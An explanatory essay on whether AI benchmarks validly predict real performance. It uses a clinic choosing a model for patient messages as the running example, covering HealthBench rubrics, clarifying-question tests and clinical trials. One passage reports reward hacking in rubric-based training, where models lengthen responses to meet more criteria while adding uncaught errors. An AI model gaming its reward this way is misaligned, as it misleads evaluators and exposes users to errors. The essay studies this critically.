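Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The right-hand column of the table applies them to a test of answers to patients.

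| Recommendation | Example for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Define the quality | Decide whether an accurate answer can omit a warning |
| Measure only that quality | Check that models don't lose marks for formatting |
| Use representative questions | Draw them at random from real messages |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Identify the questions that come from exams |
| Prepare for contamination, where test questions end up in training data | Keep some questions unpublished |
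| Compare models statistically | Report a margin of error with each score |
| Analyse the errors | Separate ignorance from misread messages |
| Justify the test's validity | Explain why a high score should mean good answers for patients |

They don't expect every benchmark to meet every item, and suggest that builders explain the ones they skip.

### Defining accuracy before building the test

The first recommendation is also the main concern of Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. They describe four levels of measurement. The first is the background concept, the loose collection of meanings that a word such as "accuracy" has for different people. Researchers should narrow this to an explicit definition, then build instruments that match it, such as annotation guidelines and scoring rules, and only then take measurements. They argue that AI researchers often jump from the loose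 concept to the instruments, which makes it hard to know what the numbers mean.

The stereotyping benchmarks StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs define a stereotype so generally that crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, for example about whether a true generalization about a group counts. TruthfulQA defines its standard more clearly. Lin and colleagues specified that they meant literal truth about the real world, so readers can see that the standard doesn't suit a horror game.

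The clinic might define an accurate answer as one that contradicts nothing in current national guidance and includes any warning that applies to the patient's recorded conditions. A patient who knows nothing about the grading software could still object that this definition allows answers nobody can understand. Wallach and colleagues see this as a major advantage of settling the definition separately, since most people affected by a test can't easily criticize its code.

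They add that evidence of validity doesn't automatically carry over to a new context. If the vendor had validated its test with patients in Boston, the clinic would still have to check whether it was valid in Leeds.

A related paper, *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities*, calls for the same care in defining the context. It frames a measurement as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For the clinic, this could be the share of dangerous answers among all replies to its adult patients in a year. A score of 90 percent on a medical benchmark also describes a population, but that population is the set of questions chosen for the test.

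Wallach and colleagues consider the objection that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that this isn't good enough now that people use these systems in so many real settings. Their reply is reasonable, but the paper illustrates the framework with examples and doesn't compare decisions made with and without it. They also concede that better measurements won't necessarily improve how people build or use AI.

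### Fitting the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues take a more practical approach, because nobody can build a new test for every claim. They start with existing tests and ask which claims the results can support. They follow the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in this, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

The validity critique's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is fairly direct evidence that a model can answer other multiple-choice questions in those subjects. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialized scientific questions in general, and much weaker evidence of a general ability to reason.

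The evidence needed to support a claim depends on whether the claim is about something measurable or an abstract quality, and on whether the test measured what the claim is about. The table applies these two distinctions to the clinic.

| Claim based on the 90 percent score | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can answer other questions like those in the test | The test covers the subject well, and the result holds under other conditions |
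| The model will answer this clinic's messages correctly | Scores on the test predict correct answers to such messages |
| The model is factual | The test measures factuality rather than, say, willingness to guess |

The clinic needs the second claim, which is easier to check than the third because doctors can grade a sample of answers. Researchers don't always have that option. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the same framework for qualities such as situational awareness but leaves out criterion validity because no accepted standard exists for these qualities.

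A claim about an abstract quality also needs some theory. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that this theory should be a nomological network, a map of how a quality relates to other qualities and to observable results. A network for factual recall might predict that a model knows more about famous people than obscure ones, and that rewording a question doesn't change the answer. If rewording often changed the answer, the test would be partly measuring sensitivity to wording. Salaudeen and colleagues also consider such networks vital, but in 2025 they wrote that AI still lacked an explicit one.

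Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), by four of these researchers, is a shorter version for officials. Its main questions are what the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. The answers can have legal consequences because the EU's AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

Developers don't always have a reason to ask these questions, because high scores attract attention whether or not they support the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a company that trains its models to do better on a poorly chosen test may only be teaching to the test. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. Researchers keep the methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the others, so the surviving methods suit that benchmark especially well.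 A score that predicts good answers for patients this year may therefore predict them less well after developers spend a year trying to raise it.

### How well one test predicts another

There is still a good case for relying on general benchmarks, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The clinic may therefore learn from a public score much of what it would learn from a test of its own, without having to create one. Salaudeen and colleagues accept part of this argument, observing that training methods that improve results on several benchmarks also tend to help with new, real-world tasks.

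Kearns (2025) examined these correlations in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using a public leaderboard of models with downloadable weights. The data cover 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly reasoning puzzles. Many of the models may be closely related, so the sample is probably less informative than its size suggests. An earlier study of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

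The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, where 1 means both rank the models identically. Correlations ranged from 0.11, between a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve recalling details from lists. Larger models generally do better, which accounts for part of the correlation. After Kearns adjusted each task's scores for model size, the average fell to 0.48.

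A latent factor model tests whether a few underlying abilities could produce such a pattern. In its simplest form,

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one model's scores, f is a shorter list of its abilities, L gives the strength of the link between each ability and each score, and e is the error specific to each task. The software estimates L and f from the scores. If two tests measure the same ability, both should have strong links to it, which is evidence of convergent validity. A test of something else should have a weaker link, which is evidence of discriminant validity.

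The simplest factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72 percent of the variation that the tasks have in common. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size, and built a version in which abilities can depend on size and scores follow an S-shaped curve, levelling off near chance at the bottom and near 100 percent at the top. In that version, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent, which weakens the case for relying on a single general score.

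Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by leaving out size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no term for size gave almost the same split, 41, 37 and 14 percent. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

How well some scores predict others is more relevant to the clinic. Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the omitted task to link it to those abilities, and predicted the top 20 percent. The mean squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for an older method that also uses the other scores, and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone.

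The new model's lead over the older method isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it comes from a single task. But both did far better than size alone, so results on some tests help predict results on others.

They are much more informative about some tasks than others. The error was below 0.1 for the two most predictable tasks and 5.9 for the least predictable. The clinic can't easily tell which of these its own work resembles. All 19 tasks come from one collection and use multiple-choice questions, and patients' messages probably differ from any of them more than the puzzles differ from each other.

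The correlations also cover models from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, while the clinic will choose among a few of the best. Height predicts skill at basketball in the general population, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Similarly, a small gap between two leading models on a general test may be weak evidence of which will do better in Leeds.

Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores and accuracy on the clinic's messages wouldn't show that the model is accurate enough. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on the messages than on the benchmark, the correlation would be 1, but the model that scored 90 percent on the benchmark would get 60 percent of the messages right. A general score is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, but the clinic still has to find out whether the best model on that list is accurate enough.

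### A framework tied to the context of use

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposes a framework for deciding whether a model is good enough for a stated purpose. It is meant for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It defines credibility as trust, based on evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. The FDA uses "context of use" to mean the model's specific role and scope in answering a question, which is narrower than context in the sense of the date, place, user and other facts that can change an answer.

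The framework has seven steps. A company defines the question it wants to answer, defines the model's context of use, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to establish the model's credibility for that use, carries out the plan, and documents the results and any departures from it. Finally, it decides whether the model is adequate. Writing the plan first makes it harder to lower the standard after seeing disappointing results.

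The uses that the FDA lists include handling reports of side effects from drugs already on sale. Suppose a company has a model pick out the reports that describe serious reactions. If staff read every report and the model only decides the order, they will still find a serious case that the model misses, but a little later. If staff read only the reports that the model picks, they may never find that case. The model and its benchmark scores are the same in both arrangements, but the second requires stronger evidence, because the guidance calls for stricter testing and better performance when the risk is higher.

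The 2025 document is a draft, and even a final version would contain recommendations, not binding rules. Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (July 2026) that turnover among senior officials had made it uncertain how quickly the agency's AI strategy would proceed.

The guidance also wouldn't cover a chatbot for patients, even at an American clinic, unless the chatbot produced evidence for regulatory decisions about drugs. The agency is separately considering medical devices that use generative AI, with an approach that RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes as "competency-based".

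*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a scheme that could apply to the clinic. Each important claim about a system would need a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence. The provider would supply evidence of the system's abilities and known limitations, and the organisation using the system would have to justify relying on that evidence in its own setting. A designated assessor would then check whether the evidence supports the intended use. The proposal sets no universal accuracy threshold, because the evidence required depends on how severe the errors are, who they affect, whether they are reversible, and what the alternatives are.

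This division of work is sensible because the vendor can explain how it chose its questions and checked its answer key, but only the clinic has its patients' messages. A basic local check can be small. If doctors marked 300 randomly chosen answers and found 270 of them right, the clinic could estimate the model's accuracy at 90 percent, give or take about 3.4 points. Ruling out rare but dangerous errors takes many more answers. If none of the 300 was dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

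## Dialogue tests and expert rubrics that reward asking for context

Patients who write to a clinic often leave out a fact that determines the right answer, such as a stomach ulcer or a pregnancy. A good doctor would ask, but most benchmarks give a model no credit for asking. Dialogue tests address this by withholding facts and supplying them when the model asks. Expert rubrics score a single reply, but can award points for a good question or an answer that covers several possibilities.

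### How MediQ withholds facts

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns medical exam questions into conversations. Most of the questions come from MedQA, a multiple-choice set in which each question begins with a patient's record. *MediQ* gives the model only the patient's age, gender and main complaint, along with the question and the options, and withholds the rest of the record.

In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, little appetite and constant tiredness, and the model has to choose the best of four drugs. According to the rest of the record, she also feels hopeless, can't concentrate, has lost 8.8 pounds and drinks a glass of wine instead of eating. Those facts suggest depression. A model that doesn't ask for them could easily pick the sleeping pill among the options.

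The conversation proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes a first assessment, including what it still needs to know.
2. It rates its confidence that it can answer, for example on a five-point scale.
3. If its confidence is below a set threshold, it asks the patient one question.
4. A second language model plays the patient. It breaks the record into single facts and replies with the ones that bear on the question.
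5. The model adds the reply to its notes and goes back to step 2. Once its confidence reaches the threshold, it stops and chooses an option.

Li and colleagues tried three methods of simulating the patient, and having it select facts was the most reliable. With this method, the record supported 89 percent of the patient's statements on average, compared with 56 percent when the second model just answered from the record.

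The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two of the four models on MedQA cases. Both models are now obsolete, so the differences between rows matter more than the scores.

| What the model had | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 36.7 | 46.3 |
| Age, gender and main complaint as well | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| The same, and permission to ask questions | 42.2 | 55.1 |
| The same, and the best method for deciding when to ask | 50.2 | 60.9 |
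| The full record | 55.8 | 84.7 |

Both models did slightly worse when allowed to ask questions. In most cases they asked none, and the questions they did ask were often repetitive or about things the record didn't cover. Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions from GPT-3.5's conversations and rewrote what was left as a paragraph. The model's accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above its score without questions. It had therefore collected useful facts but used them poorly in dialogue form.

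The best method had the model explain its confidence rating and averaged three such ratings. Li and colleagues report that this closed about half of the gap between partial and full information, but that figure is for GPT-3.5. Llama 3 70B had a much larger gap of 26.2 points and recovered only 2.4 of them.

MediQ accepts only one of the listed options, so a model can't give a conditional answer such as "this drug if the patient drinks, that one if she doesn't". It also combines several skills in one score. *ALFA* (2025) separates them by changing only the model that writes the questions and keeping the same models for deciding when to stop asking and what to answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) adds the option of deferring the case, which may be the best choice when no question would settle it.

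### Clarifying questions outside medicine

*iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone for its owner. The requests leave out some details that are in the owner's history and others that only the owner knows. For example, an agent asked to book the usual restaurant for Friday might find the restaurant in past bookings but have to ask how many people are coming.

Only the owner knows some of the details the agent needs. The benchmark measures the share of these details that the agent asks about (recall) and the share of its questions that are necessary (precision). The best agent's recall was 44.3 percent, and precision ranged from 60 to 77 percent.

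Other tests from October 2026, the same month as *iPrefBench*, gave similar results. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that use a computer on someone's behalf, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23 percent of runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 percent. No other model did so in more than 5 percent. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out and 53 percent were about one the user had already stated. Some of the questions about stated requirements may have been sensible checks before an action, since users sometimes asked to review things first.

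*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that when a request's goal is unclear, getting the missing information would raise the task success rate by about 15 percentage points.

The simulated user is a weakness of all such tests. The patient in MediQ replies with facts from a tidy record and never misunderstands a question, forgets a drug or hides a drinking habit. Real patients do all of these things, so a model may get less information from them.

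Simulated users can also make things up. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78 percent of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9 percent contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Simulated users may therefore have caused some of the failures.

### Charging for needless questions

If a test rewards every question, a model can learn to ask about everything. The penalty rule for wrong answers can be extended to prevent this. Suppose that a wrong answer loses L points, that asking raises the chance of a right answer from p₀ to p₁, and that a question costs the user the equivalent of c points. Asking is then better than answering at once when

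(p₁ − p₀) · (1 + L) > c

In the tap-water example, asking for the person's location can raise that chance from 70 to 100 percent. With L at 1, the question is worth asking if it deducts less than 0.6 points. Asking someone why they want to know who was president in 1955 is never worth it, because p₁ and p₀ are equal.

One of the simpler methods in existing benchmarks is to mix vague requests with complete ones and mark the model on both. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask, was tested on such a mixture. Its agent asked about 85.6 percent of the vague instructions and made the right decision on 84 percent of all instructions. An agent that always asked would get 100 percent on the first measure but be wrong about every complete instruction. *CLEAT* also found that methods with similar rates of asking could differ substantially in how often they made the right decision.

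*LHAW* (2026) flags an agent that repeats a question, asks for something the task already states, or asks three or more questions for little improvement. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) counts how many of an agent's questions were the right ones and how many of those helped it make progress. An agent that asks a good question but ignores the reply scores well on the first count and badly on the second.

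How much a question burdens the user also depends on context. A doctor whose patient is collapsing may not have time to answer even one, though someone planning a holiday may happily answer five. Experts who write a separate rubric for each conversation can take this into account.

### How HealthBench awards points

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user message for the model to answer. Some are synthetic, and others come from people trying to expose weaknesses in models. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria. The median is 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark in Chinese.

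Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model judge decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is

score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

The final result is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

Two of the seven themes deal directly with context. The 594 context-seeking conversations test whether a model notices missing details and asks for them. The 1,098 global-health conversations test whether it adapts its advice to local resources, diseases and customs.

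Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, print several conversations from a test of their own company's clinical assistant. In one, the user asked about a haemophilia patient with a large joint bleed whose blood pressure was still falling after being given clotting factor. The assistant gave reasonable but incomplete advice, which was to give fluids and continue the clotting factor, adjusting the dose to blood tests.

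The printed rubric has four criteria: telling the user within the first two sentences to call for help (+10), failing to tell them to call (−10), mentioning fluids (+7), and giving a specific dose of clotting factor (+8). The positive points add up to 25. The first row of the table shows the assistant's real reply, and the other rows are invented for comparison.

| Reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
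| Fluids and clotting factor, no dose, no call for help | −10 + 7 | −0.12 |
| The same, but starts by telling the user to call for help | 10 + 7 | 0.68 |
| The same, and gives a dose | 10 + 7 + 8 | 1.00 |
| Only asks where the patient is, what they weigh and which type of haemophilia they have | −10 | −0.40 |

The user hasn't said whether the patient is in a hospital, which determines whom to call. The first criterion accepts calling an emergency number, intensive-care staff or a hospital's rapid response team, depending on the setting. A model can cover both cases in one sentence by telling the user to call the rapid response team, or an ambulance if they are outside a hospital. The right dose depends on the patient's weight and type of haemophilia, but the model can give an amount per kilogram for each type.

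This rubric therefore rewards a conditional answer and gives the lowest score to a reply that only asks questions, which is right in an emergency. Another example, about a tuberculosis patient who is rapidly getting worse, awards 5 points for staying relevant and not seeking unnecessary context. In a third, a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to say more. Asking questions would be pointless, so the rubric rewards a suitably cautious answer that advises seeing a professional.

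The scoring also lets enough minor points make up for a serious omission. If the rubric for the bleeding patient had included another 30 points for useful details, a reply with all of those details and no call for help could have scored well. *ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to a reply that meets too few of its 30 criteria, but a reply could still pass that threshold without meeting the most important criterion.

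### How well physicians and judges agree

HealthBench originally used GPT-4.1 as its judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. This result is more reassuring the more closely the physicians agreed.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 physician judgments that OpenAI released for this check. In most cases, two physicians judged whether the same reply met the same criterion, and they disagreed 22.5 percent of the time. The physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met. Two people marking criteria as met at random at the same rate would disagree about 35 percent of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than chance, but not by a wide margin.

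Disagreement was highest for context-seeking conversations, at 30 percent. It was also higher when a conversation lacked enough context (35 percent) than when it had enough (26 percent). Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference. Scores are therefore probably least reliable on the conversations that test whether a model asks for context.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that filling in missing information could help physicians agree. But the context-seeking conversations are meant to test whether a model asks for that information, so they need to leave it out. It might be better for the rubric to specify which missing facts a model should ask about. Even that might not help much, because missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

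The released judgments cover just 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so they don't show how reliably a judge applies the thousands of criteria that were each written for one conversation. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested judges on criteria of that second kind when they adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. The best of nine judge set-ups had an F-score of 0.85 against the physicians' final verdicts, compared with 0.76 between individual physicians. This doesn't show that the judge was better than a physician, because the final verdicts came from a review that had settled disagreements, and such verdicts are easier to match than one physician's opinion.

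### Criteria that fit one country

Hisada and colleagues also studied the effect of using a rubric in another country. They had 18 models reply in Japanese and graded the replies with both a direct translation of the original rubrics and a version that Japanese physicians had adapted.

One conversation about chest pain was translated from Brazilian Portuguese into Japanese. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The reply scored 0.51 on the translated rubric, which required a Brazilian number and penalized the reply for not suggesting aspirin. It scored 0.84 on the rubric adapted for Japan. Of the 54 replies from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about emergency numbers, while 48 met the Japanese one.

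The Brazilian numbers were right for a user in Brazil, so the fault lies in the translation rather than the original rubric. But the same problem arises whenever a developer uses HealthBench scores as evidence of how a model performs in a country that the benchmark's physicians didn't have in mind. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that nearly 17 percent of HealthBench's scenarios contained something that didn't fit Japanese practice.

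Average scores barely reflect the problem. In the 44 cases where the conversation stayed the same, the judge's verdict changed for 17.7 percent of the criteria that the adaptation had reworded. It also changed for 7.3 percent of the unaltered criteria, because the judge isn't perfectly consistent. Yet over all 79 cases, the models' average score rose by only 0.027, and their ranking stayed much the same.

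More than a third of the faults the Japanese team corrected were in the original rubrics. One rubric awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for it. Another deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice.

Local norms also affect how much detail is helpful. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) found that HealthBench sometimes gave low scores to sexual and reproductive health answers that local clinicians would consider safe and practical. People with limited literacy preferred a short list of next steps and warning signs to detailed guidance. The paper recommends keeping HealthBench as a base and adding checks specific to a region and date.

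*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no reason why one criterion is worth more than another, and proposes generating criteria automatically from medical guidelines. This would make the reasons easier to check, but guidelines differ between countries and go out of date.

### Longer answers and current scores

A reply that includes more is likely to meet more criteria, so it can score higher even if judges aren't biased towards long text. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, but a group of answer sets averaging about 520 characters per answer did no better than a group averaging 230. The judges gave credit for the criteria an answer covered, and longer answers tended to cover more of them.

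Training on rubrics can encourage longer responses with errors that the rubrics miss. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training as the model met more criteria. On HealthBench, it grew by a factor of 1.7. Any added claim may be wrong, and an error affects the score only if one of the rubric's criteria covers it.

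OpenAI now adjusts scores for length. The formula, as given in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), is

adjusted score = s − k · (ℓ − 2,000)

where s is the original score, ℓ is the length of the reply in characters, and k is a fixed rate for each version of the benchmark. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians, each additional 500 characters costs 1.47 points out of 100.

The adjustment can change which model ranks first. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives these results for two models on HealthBench Professional, run without extended reasoning. The lengths can be calculated from the two scores.

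| Model | Original score | Adjusted score | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 | 57.8 | about 5,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 59.1 | about 3,100 |

GPT-5.6 Sol comes first if the penalty is above about 1.2 points per 500 characters. OpenAI's penalty is only slightly higher than that. The company estimated it by running its own models at different levels of detail (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). Other companies' models may gain more or less from extra length, so the order of these two is uncertain.

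The adjustment also gives developers a length to aim for. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that was told to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler but never doses or warning signs. Its average reply shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Readers probably benefit from the shorter replies, so in this case the penalty may have worked as intended.

Replies under 2,000 characters earn a bonus, which happens to favour clarifying questions. A 200-character question would gain about 11 points on the original HealthBench, where the rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters. A conditional answer that covers five possible situations may lose points for its length, even if it saves the user a further exchange.

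In 2025, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o, 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for GPT-5 with reasoning, all without the length adjustment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra an adjusted score of 58.3 and an original score of 56.9, about ten points below GPT-5's. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse advice, because GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged only 1,760 characters and, at OpenAI's rate, an extra 1,700 would be worth about ten points. The test conditions may also have changed.

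OpenAI believes HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling" for leading models, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that this version has 525 conversations with clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that at its launch in April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and physician-written replies scored 43.7, although the physicians had unlimited time and web access. By September, GPT-6 Astra had an adjusted score of 64.7. The comparison with physicians may favor the models, since a busy doctor might see no need to write down everything a rubric rewards.

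These overall scores don't show how often a model asks for missing information. The adapted Japanese benchmark reports context awareness separately. It was the weakest of the five qualities measured, averaging 0.38 across the 18 models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest on context awareness, at 0.67, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest overall score. A developer whose users often leave out important facts might reasonably prefer GPT-6.1 Sol.

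## Trials with real users and tests built for one setting

Dialogue tests and rubrics can show whether a model asks for a missing fact, but not what a person does after reading its reply. Researchers can get that evidence of criterion validity only by giving the model to people, which is slower and more expensive than running a benchmark.

### Members of the public judging medical scenarios

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, with 1,298 online participants who reflected the make-up of the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out and another about a new mother who is always exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see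 a GP or go to A&E. The trial randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they normally would, which for most people was a search engine.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases and chose a correct course of action in 56.3 percent, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose a correct course of action in less than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search tools named the condition more than 40 percent of the time, a statistically significant improvement over chatbot users.

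A patient needs to take the right action more than to know the name of the disease. Accuracy in choosing an action fell by only about 12 points, compared with the drop from 95 to 35 percent in naming the disease, but the models alone chose the wrong action in more than four cases out of ten. Even people who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have done the wrong thing.

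The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Participants often left out facts or got them wrong, because they didn't know what the model needed. The models sometimes gave misleading information, or mixed good and bad advice that people found hard to tell apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

Two participants described the same scenario, a type of stroke called a subarachnoid haemorrhage, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised getting help immediately. The other reported a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it might be a migraine and recommended resting in a dark room.

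The second person left out an important fact, the headache's sudden start, which is one of the main signs doctors look for. Science News presents this omission as a small change in wording that had a large and unexplained effect. Even without that fact, the model's advice was poor, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can indicate meningitis, which is also an emergency.

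Neither question benchmarks nor simulated users predicted how badly people would do. The trial included only three models, so it can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores tend to help people more. But it does show that a model can have nearly all the knowledge a test covers and still help people no more than a search engine does.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and people with real symptoms may describe them differently or take the advice more seriously. The models also date from 2024. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that the models were already so accurate that it would have been hard to improve their medical knowledge, and that "the problem was interaction with people." A newer model could do better by asking whether the headache came on suddenly, though the tests in the previous section suggest that many models still ask questions too rarely.

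### An AI tool in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work. The tool reads the notes as a clinician types them and shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. It never talks to patients, and the clinician makes every decision.

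*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work it took to fit the tool to the clinics. The model's instructions included Penda's own procedures, a summary of the relevant guidelines, and examples of what should trigger each colour of alert. Early versions recommended tests that the clinics didn't have, and gave so many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history that clinicians might have started ignoring them. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast. Models that reason for longer can handle hard questions better, but their advice might arrive after the clinician has already explained the treatment to the patient.

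Some local problems remained. Clinicians asked for more Kenyan guidelines and locally available drugs. Tablets are often a better choice than injections, but one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medication down.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

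In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could be due to chance. Penda then improved the tool's speed, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so its benchmark score would have been the same before and after these changes.

The raters saw only the written record, and the tool also affected what clinicians wrote. By the end, the median note was about 600 characters for clinicians with the tool and 490 for the others. A fuller note can make a decision look better justified even if the patient gets the same care. The raters agreed only modestly about which records contained errors (0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). OpenAI, whose model Penda was using, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

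In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they didn't feel better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients. The difference wasn't statistically significant. A second trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used patients' health as its main measure.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
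|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,347 patients analysed |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and personal feedback | No additional incentives |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

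In the second trial, treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it.

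As in the first study, reviewers rated the written diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this improvement in its headline, but the better records didn't lead to a measurable improvement in health within two weeks.

One reason may be that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Reviewers judged 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 20 percent in full and 57 percent in part, and the reviewers considered 72 percent of the clinicians' responses unjustified. The control group may also have improved. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some control clinicians may already have used the tool for weeks and learned from it.

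Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool among 4,693 patients. Even if the reviewers were right in every case, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,560. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 250 serious events.

### ARIA's three kinds of testing

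The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine laboratory tests with observation of users in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of evaluation. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people use it in ordinary conditions.

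Suppose the application plans meals and some users have a peanut allergy. Model testing could check whether it correctly identifies peanuts as an ingredient in satay sauce. In red teaming, testers could try to get it to recommend satay to someone who has mentioned the allergy. Field testing might show that many users don't mention their allergies, in which case the first two tests would provide little evidence about those users' safety.

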